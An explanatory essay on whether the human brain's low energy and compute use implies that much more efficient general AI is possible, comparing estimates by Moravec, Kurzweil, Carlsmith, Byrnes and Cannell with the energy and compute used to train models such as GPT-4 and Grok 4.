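# Does the brain's efficiency show that far more compute-efficient general AI is possible?

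## What does the argument from the brain's efficiency claim?

The human brain runs on roughly twenty watts, less than most incandescent light bulbs. With that power and a few decades of ordinary experience, people learn languages and trades, prove theorems and run companies. Current AI uses far more energy and data to acquire its abilities. To build a large language model (LLM), a network that learns mainly by predicting text, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for months on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

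Some researchers treat the contrast as evidence about what computers could do. They argue that the brain is a physical system that learns, so its method of learning must be possible, and that this method uses a small fraction of the resources the AI industry uses. If someone worked out the method, the world's existing chips might run a great many artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Almost every step in this argument is disputed, partly because it combines claims of very different strength.

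### What "efficient" means here

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication, on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), is a chip built for AI workloads and runs at 10^14 FLOP/s or more.

An AI system uses computation in two phases, training and inference. During training, a learning algorithm uses data to adjust the network's internal settings, and the total FLOP this takes is the system's training compute. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training happens once, but inference uses more compute every time someone uses the model.

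"Efficiency" can then mean any of these:

- Energy efficiency is computation per joule, and depends mainly on the hardware.
- Compute efficiency is capability per FLOP, and depends on the algorithm and its data.
- Sample efficiency is capability per unit of data or experience.

A system can be efficient in one sense and inefficient in another. Take a schoolchild multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper. The child learned the method from a few dozen worked examples, which is excellent sample efficiency. The child's brain is also energy-efficient. If it performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on twenty watts, it uses much less energy per operation than a gaming GPU. But the multiplication takes a couple of minutes, and at that rate the brain has used about 10^17 FLOP to get an answer that a chip gets with one. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same mismatch in *When will computer hardware match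 the human brain?* (1998). He rated human skill at general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second, but estimated that a computer would need 10^14 instructions per second to match the brain's overall performance.

The brain runs on only twenty watts, but that might mean only that neurons are very good hardware, which would not be evidence of a better algorithm. The case for a better algorithm has to rest on how many operations the brain performs and how little experience it needs.

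### The argument, step by step

1. The human brain is generally intelligent. One basic design, in some eight billion copies, produced farming, science and rockets, and nobody had to redesign it for each.
2. It runs on about twenty watts and performs a limited number of operations, often put near 10^15 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
3. It learns within one lifetime. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a whole upbringing costs about 10^24 FLOP. This is the brain's lifetime compute.
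4. Today's leading AI models train on far more computation than that, and on far more data.
5. So at least one learning algorithm exists that reaches general intelligence with much less computation and data than current methods use.
6. People can find that algorithm, or one about as good, by studying the brain or by inventing it independently.
7. Once they have it, accelerators already installed could run a large population of capable agents at once. Installed computing power that a better algorithm could use immediately goes by the name of compute overhang.

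Three conclusions come out of this list, and a reader can accept one without the next. The mildest is that the algorithm exists, and it needs only steps 1 to 4. Even so, it leans on two assumptions that the list leaves unstated. One is that silicon can do what neurons do for a similar number of operations. The other is that a single lifetime is the right bill to look at, when evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain that does the learning. (Defenders usually answer that the genome is too small to hold much learned content.)

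Discoverability, step 6, requires all of that plus some reason to think human researchers can find the algorithm, which its existence alone doesn't provide. Steven Byrnes, the argument's most thorough recent advocate, uses the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, to show that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still escape clever people with every incentive to find it. This is his reply to those who think somebody would have found the algorithm by now. But the example also weakens the case for discoverability, since a proof that nobody has found in more than 150 years may stay unfound for another 150.

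Even the whole list of steps does not establish suddenness, the claim that the discovery would cause an abrupt jump in what AI can do. Step 7 describes a large population of agents at the end of the process, which could come after ten years of visible progress. A jump also requires early, partly correct versions of the algorithm to be nearly useless, so that nobody invests heavily in them and nobody outside the field notices. If these versions are useful, companies will build them on enormous clusters long before anyone has the efficient one.

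### From Moravec to Yudkowsky

At first, and for a long time, people compared the brain with computer hardware mostly to predict when machines would match it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a review of his own forecasts, Moravec describes estimating the work done by the retina and scaling it up to the whole brain. That gave 10 trillion operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In his 1998 paper, he raised the estimate to 10^14 instructions per second and again expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Moravec thought that AI improved about as fast as researchers' computers did, so hardware was the main constraint and the programs would follow.

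That paper also contains two other parts of the modern argument. Moravec noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. He also noted that software has an advantage over people in learning, because a company trains a program once and every customer's copy comes fully trained.

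The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the comparison famous. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that imitating the function of the brain's regions would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating its neurons and connections in detail would take about 10^19. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that a thousand dollars would buy the brain's computing power within about twenty years, but called it "more controversial" whether the software would exist. He also applied step 7 to the whole world, though without the algorithm. In a reconstruction of his forecast by the research group AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the new computing power the world builds each year roughly equals that of all living human brains by the early 2030s.

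Moravec's date for the hardware was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU on sale by January 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to his figure (an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same, but the difference hardly matters at this precision). Nobody has achieved human-level general intelligence on one. Either the brain does much more computing than Moravec supposed, or we lack the right algorithm. People were discussing the second possibility by about 2008, when the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raised the possibility that someone would find AI's "secret sauce" only after the power to run a human mind had become cheap and plentiful, so that the overhang of unused computing capacity would collapse all at once.

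Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, took the existence claim much further than Moravec or Kurzweil. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though he guessed that getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes could find no written justification for the claim.

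Yudkowsky still rejects using brain figures to predict when AGI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (Yudkowsky 2021) begins with Moravec's 1988 projection of strong AI around 2010. The best-known later forecast of this type, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions critics attacked at the time have held up, but the date no longer looks plausible.

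### Byrnes's version

Byrnes (2025), a physicist by training who now works on AGI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that the brain has and LLMs lack. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which he describes as some 100 million copies of roughly the same unit, all running more or less one learning algorithm from a random start. Dozens of contradictory theories try to explain what the unit does, and the simulations built on them are still rudimentary, so he thinks a powerful algorithm has yet to be discovered. In his view, LLM developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering labour. He calls a system that works on the cortex's principles brain-like AGI.

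His estimate of the hardware is startling. He expects one consumer gaming GPU to be enough for an AGI that thinks at human level and human speed, and enough to train it from scratch as well. The reasoning is in an earlier post, Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he takes 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit on what is needed and gives 75% odds that an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. (That is after developers have spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.)

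To developers of LLMs, training on the same card sounds odder than running on it, because they are used to training runs that take far more computation than any one use of the model. Byrnes points out that the ratio is much smaller for brains, since turning a newborn into a twenty-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, probably extrapolated from LLMs, that training takes several hundred million times the computation of running one copy for a year. Byrnes admits that he has no great explanation for the difference.

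The figure that people quote most often from *Foom & Doom 1* is that AGI will need 1000 times less training compute than LLMs used in 2022. The benchmark is OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the claim amounts to about 2 × 10^22. It is worth seeing how much of that the brain supports:

| Assumed rate for the brain | Lifetime compute (10^9 seconds) | GPT-4's training compute as a multiple |
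|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, the common central estimate | 10^24 FLOP | 20 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper limit | 10^23 FLOP | 200 |
| 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1000 |

So the factor of 1000 depends on a low estimate of the brain's computation, or on an artificial learner that needs less computation than a growing person does. Byrnes believes the low estimate but says he is guessing. Training on the single gaming card also seems optimistic, since an RTX 4090 at full speed would need more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes allows that one card might take "many months" and expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, those would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he predicts. A small company or a university group could still afford ten such chips.

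He concludes from this that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, and that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, could soon follow the first impressive results. Getting from one to the other might take zero to thirty person-years of research and at most about two calendar years, even if the AI does nothing to improve itself. He expects the new algorithm in "probably 5 to 25 years". He also believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this premise in the essay.

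### Where the disagreement lies

By Byrnes's count, more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are already on a continuous path to superintelligence, which would make a new kind of algorithm unnecessary. Others think his hardware figures are too low. In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was that an AI matching humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that a gaming GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas the brain's operations are sparse. Some argue that evolution did much of the brain's learning in advance, over millions of lifetimes. Another objection is that a modern adult's abilities depend heavily on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, which a count of one brain's operations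 leaves out.

Economically minded critics doubt that such a valuable algorithm could have gone undiscovered while companies spent billions looking for better ones. Sceptics about neuroscience reply that the brain may be messier than LLMs, with no simple core to find. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a far more efficient algorithm may be possible but expects weaker versions to come first, probably in combination with LLMs. As a result, the commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a giant cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

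## How much computation does the brain perform?

Brains don't carry out floating-point operations, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do a brain's work. The argument's second step uses one such estimate, about 10^15 FLOP/s, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the estimate of the brain's lifetime compute.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which most estimates round up to 10^11. A typical neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own through one long fibre, the axon. Pumps in the neuron's membrane maintain a voltage across it. If incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon.

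The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can make it release chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The expected size of this voltage change is the synapse's weight. Learning changes the weights, among other things.

Roughly, a neuron adds up the weights of the synapses where spikes have just arrived and fires if the total is high enough. The units in artificial neural networks do something similar. Most disagreement about the brain's computation is over how much this simple description leaves out.

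### What Carlsmith set out to estimate

Many later estimates start from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that his sample may lean towards low figures. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. He assumed that the right software is available and that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy.

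He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river that already has one bridge. If the old bridge is brick, you can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, you can work out how many bricks would carry the same traffic, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

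An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s means that a computer of that speed would be enough, given the right program. It is not an estimate of the minimum needed or of the brain's actual speed. For some tasks the minimum is clearly much lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. But Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks.

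### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's working parts. A cell contains an enormous amount of chemistry, but a process inside it can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out or summarise the rest. Most of the signals are spikes, and the main sum counts how often spikes reach synapses:

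| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP for each arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the energy that spikes use keeps the average rate much lower. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he put the cortex's average at 0.16. Earlier figures were probably too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on this rate. Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 calculations per second for a detailed simulation assumes 200 events per second at each synapse, hundreds of times more than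 Lennie's energy calculation allows, and 1,000 calculations per event.

The estimate of one FLOP per spike assumes a crude model in which the receiving neuron adds one weight to a running total. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, and one study found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse. Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for processes the crude model omits. It includes 40 FLOPs, one engineer's estimate for modeling a synapse's channels as they open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and the rest is a margin for unknowns.

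The estimate counts no computation for a synapse when no spike reaches it. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would perform 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and its total FLOP/s would be that number multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith thinks a synapse doesn't need these updates while its weight isn't changing.

He also has to pay for working out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem negligible, but a model may need to check every neuron at every time step, whether or not anything has happened. His figures for several neuron models, scaled up to 10^11 cells, cover an extraordinary range:

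| Model of one neuron | Cost | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the main electrical currents | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates one detailed neuron | 10^7 FLOP per ms | 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more detailed than necessary, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree. Without that detail, his estimate of the compute needed for neuron firing stays within the same range as his estimate for synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

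Learning is a large source of uncertainty in these estimates, although many of its processes are slow and so need less frequent computation. The brain also signals in ways other than spikes, including chemicals that diffuse widely, direct electrical contacts between cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith doesn't deny that these matter, but he argues that they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than spikes, and so unlikely to account for most of the computation.

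### The other three methods

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, and scales up. In an early example, Moravec estimated that matching the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, takes 10^9 calculations per second. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his own work, lists scaling factors from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it also anticipates moving objects and adapts to changing light, for example. Deep networks that predict the output of retinal cells need something like 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up, that gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s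 for the whole brain.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation, scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and his more extreme choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

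Physics supplies a different kind of figure. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary arithmetic erases bits. An idealised computer running on the brain's twenty watts could therefore perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 if it used today's circuit designs for multiplication. This would be a firm ceiling if the brain worked like such a computer, but in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks that the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, partly because several of the physicists and engineers he consulted were confident that it falls far below. (How near the brain comes to physical limits is a subject for a later section.)

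The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how much information it moves around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a huge random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain performs between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Supercomputers perform a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they can follow, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses this ratio to estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano made a looser comparison and found the brain's communication no better than that of a V100, a GPU that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s.

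The AI Impacts figure provides less independent support than it appears to. It starts from nearly the same count of spikes and synapses as the mechanistic method, then assumes about 500 FLOP per spike where Carlsmith assumes 1 to 100. That ratio describes how engineers balance supercomputers, and AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether the brain has a similar one.

Carlsmith concludes that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create". He gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21. His central figure is the midpoint of the mechanistic range in orders of magnitude, so it depends on that method's assumptions. AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, but the extremes are mostly estimates of other things, such as the compute needed to simulate the brain's chemistry.

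### Why the figure might be lower

Byrnes accepts Carlsmith's method but disputes his inputs. He thinks 10^14 is a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses, because the higher figure rests on an unexplained number in a talk and on a calculation that rounded up several quantities. He also prefers a firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second to 1. These inputs give 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, and he counts one FLOP for each.

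Byrnes then divides by "a really big factor", perhaps 100, because simulating neurons takes more computation than running the algorithm they implement. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. A December 2025 addition to the post gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful imitation of it to run at full speed on a 3 GHz computer, about a thousand times faster, though rougher imitations had run the same games acceptably on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s. Dividing by this factor is why Byrnes considers his limit of 10^14 FLOP/s so conservative.

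Some biological evidence suggests that matching what the brain does would take less computation than simulating it in detail. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to a few logarithms, multiplications and additions, which a computer could do directly. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons generate the rhythm of the stomach muscles. Simulations of a simplified version of this circuit produce very similar rhythms from very different synapse strengths, so the exact strengths can't matter much. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological detail also lets it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture. If noise makes neurons unreliable and many of them do nearly the same thing, modelling every cell may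 also be unnecessary.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it, although he notes that it's easier to show that a given amount of compute is sufficient than that it's necessary. Byrnes's factor of 100 is much less well supported, and he says he gives no justification for it. Also, only people who already understand what the neurons are doing could achieve it. Someone writing a rough console emulator knows what the games should look like and can cut corners, but no one has a comparable description of the cortex. Byrnes's largest doubt about his estimate is similarly that researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and compensate with brute force for years.

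### Why the figure might be higher

The strongest evidence for a much larger number concerns single neurons. Dendrites can generate their own spikes, and signals that arrive together on the same branch can have a combined effect that differs from their sum. The crude picture omits both, treating dendrites as if they only carried signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Dendritic spikes use energy, so they presumably do something useful.

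Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith why modeling dendrites might still take little compute. Many proposed dendritic computations amount to adding up the inputs on each branch and passing the subtotal through a simple non-linear function. Without dendrites, modeling a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 FLOP for the additions and about 10 for the final function. Dividing the inputs among ten branches raises the total only from 1,010 to 1,120. Since a dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, the compute could grow by a factor of about 11 at most.

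But this argument compares two models that process every input at every time step. Carlsmith's low estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives, and a neuron with 1,000 inputs that fire once a second receives about one spike per millisecond. If the model had to recompute 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, the estimate would rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Simple models of dendrites do predict much of a neuron's behaviour. In one test against a detailed simulation, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a neuron's behaviour, and a one-layer network explained 82%.

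In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's calculation, which Beniaguev checked, such a network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The complexity came mostly from NMDA receptors, whose effect on the cell depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

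It is unclear how reliable the 10^21 FLOP/s estimate is. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one could do the same job. More than half of its computation is in the first layer, which processes all 1,278 synaptic inputs at every step, although nearly all of them would be silent in any given millisecond in a living brain. The network also imitates a simulated neuron, and nobody has shown that the brain's abilities depend on such precise timing. A brain that performed 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s on twenty watts would also be operating close to Landauer's limit for an ideal computer, which would be remarkable given that its neurons have leaky membranes.

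Carlsmith adds that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system itself can perform. Forecasters use supercomputers to model hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane can't perform the computations a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by training a single living neuron on a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that the experiment would succeed. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figures.

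### Sparse spikes on dense chips

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and AI hardware, accepts Byrnes's count of about 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. But he objects that a gaming GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrices, which are large tables of numbers with few zeros. In the brain, each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others, and most connections are silent at any moment. To run such a network as a dense matrix, a GPU would have to multiply zeros for all the missing and silent connections. Cannell estimates that this would mean updating 10^15 synapses, mostly zeros, 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s.

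Memory bandwidth also makes it hard for a GPU to match the brain. A GPU's arithmetic units are far faster than its connection to memory, which for the RTX 4090 carries about 10^12 bytes per second. The slow connection matters less when a network trains on thousands of examples at once, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. With a single agent processing one stream of experience, the chip has to fetch a weight each time it uses one. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations per second would require 10^14 bytes per second, so Cannell concludes that a single brain-sized model would need about 100 such cards. The brain avoids this problem because its synapses both store the weights and do the arithmetic.

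Byrnes replies that an AGI need not copy each of the brain's 10^14 synapses. Based on a comparison with what LLMs store, he guesses that an adult holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. Most of this information is probably inactive at any moment, since people often need a hint before they remember something. Cannell answers that the compressed size of knowledge is a poor guide to the size of an efficient circuit, because compressed knowledge generally takes more computation to use.

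If the brain made that trade-off, Byrnes says, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 LLM, but he estimates that it gets less. He assumes that language and abstract thought occupy about a tenth of the cortex and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, so at 10^14 FLOP/s a thought uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that a comparable step of GPT-3's processing uses 3 × 10^11. Cannell estimates about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the language areas, which he regards as roughly equal. Both calculations are weak evidence, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 corresponds to one human thought.

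In June 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate of stored information to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of savants who have reportedly memorised thousands of books. The card could read that much only ten times a second. He also acknowledged that a learner may need far more storage than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be false. He now treats memory bandwidth as a specific reason he might be wrong, but he hasn't changed his odds.

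Cannell's objection doesn't affect Carlsmith's estimate, which assumes that memory and bandwidth keep up, but it does affect how people use the estimate. A chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s won't necessarily match a brain rated at 10^14. How close it comes depends on whether researchers find a dense version of the brain's algorithm. LLMs are some evidence that dense networks can do part of the cortex's job with a similar number of operations, but nobody knows whether that is true of the rest.

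### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added new estimates without narrowing the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same figure, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows two more orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and describes the question as having "no canonical answer". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) covers the computation needed to run brain emulations, a more demanding goal than matching what the brain can do, and repeats a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 study of emulation.

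*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10^18 by another. The first method multiplies the number of neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and then by the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's average rate of 0.1 to 1 times a second, the same calculation gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within his range. The first method's higher figures therefore come almost entirely from using a neuron's maximum firing rate instead of its average one.

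Recent research on single neurons still gives reasons for higher estimates but hasn't produced a better one. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) still relies on the 2020 result from Beniaguev and colleagues to show how much the simple units of artificial networks leave out. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), by Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, reviews models in which dendrites instead support learning. In these models, the separate compartments of a neuron let its synapses compute error signals that tell each synapse how to change, so the cortex could learn in roughly the way deep networks do. The review gives no estimate in FLOP. Training an artificial network on an example, which includes computing errors and updating weights, takes only about three times as much computation as running it. If dendrites are complicated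 because they do the same for the cortex, their complexity might raise the brain's total computation by only a small multiple, far less than the factor of 10,000 between Carlsmith's upper mechanistic figure and 10^21.

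## How large is the gap between the brain and today's AI, and how much of it is algorithms?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of times as much energy as a human brain uses in thirty years. Some of that gap comes from chips and some from algorithms, and only the algorithmic part supports the case for an overhang. Separating the two requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. That estimate is uncertain, so the size of the algorithmic part is uncertain too.

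### The energy comparison

A brain running on 20 watts uses 20 gigajoules in 10^9 seconds, or about 5.6 megawatt-hours (MWh). At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $450 to $1,100.

The best public figure for a machine is for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the resources AI uses, estimates that training the model took 310 gigawatt-hours. It calculated this from 246 million hours of H100 chip time, with each chip drawing at most 700 watts. It multiplied the chips' maximum energy use by 2.03 to include the other equipment in the servers and network, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips in training don't draw full power all the time.

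Grok 4 used about 56,000 times as much energy as a brain does in thirty years. The inputs to this estimate come mostly from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague", but even with a threefold error the ratio would still be many thousands to one.

What one counts on the human side matters more. A whole person uses about 100 watts, which cuts the ratio to 11,000. The average American accounts for about 81 MWh a year once heating, transport and industry are included, and on that basis Grok 4's training used as much energy as bringing up 130 Americans to the age of thirty. (A fair version would add the energy that went into making the chips and employing xAI's engineers.)

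### Why twenty watts says little about algorithms

The energy a task takes depends on how many operations it needs and how many operations the hardware performs per joule. The energy gap is therefore the product of two smaller gaps. Taking 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 gives:

| | Brain, thirty years | Grok 4's training | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
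| Energy | 2 × 10^10 joules | 1.1 × 10^15 joules | 56,000 |
| Operations | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 110 |

The factor of 500 is the algorithmic gap and the factor of 110 is the hardware gap. In orders of magnitude, algorithms account for a little over half of the total gap.

Part of the hardware gap comes from how data centres work. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so the brain is about 36 times as efficient as the chip itself. The remaining factor of three arises because the data centre also powers much besides the chips, and because Grok 4's chips averaged only a little over half their rated speed.

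The H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, but Carlsmith thought 8-bit numbers were sufficient. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so using 8-bit numbers would cut the factor of 36 to about 18.

The energy gap is a factor of 56,000 however much computation the brain performs. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, it gets about as many operations from a joule as Grok 4's data centre did, and the whole gap is algorithmic. If it performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it gets 11,000 times as many operations per joule as the data centre, and algorithms account for a factor of only five. The brain's twenty-watt power consumption alone therefore can't show how much of the gap is algorithmic.

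Advocates of the argument from power sometimes don't separate gains from better chips from gains from better algorithms. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the body's 100 watts as proof that there is "no fundamental obstacle" to a general intelligence that runs on about as much power as a large light bulb. That is right as a claim about what physics allows, but better chips might be enough to get there. Leading AI chips gain about 40% in energy efficiency each year, and if that continued, they would make up a factor of 36 in about eleven years with no change in the learning algorithm.

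### The claim that brains are not much more efficient

Some writers argue that the brain's energy advantage is mostly an illusion. They correctly point out that people often compare the energy used to train a model with the power a waking brain draws, even though energy is a total and power is a rate. A fair comparison would look at the same stage for both, either training or running.

Today's AI compares well with the brain on the energy needed to run it. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, and few people can write a good reply of several paragraphs that fast. The example favours AI, though, because agents that work on long tasks use substantially more energy.

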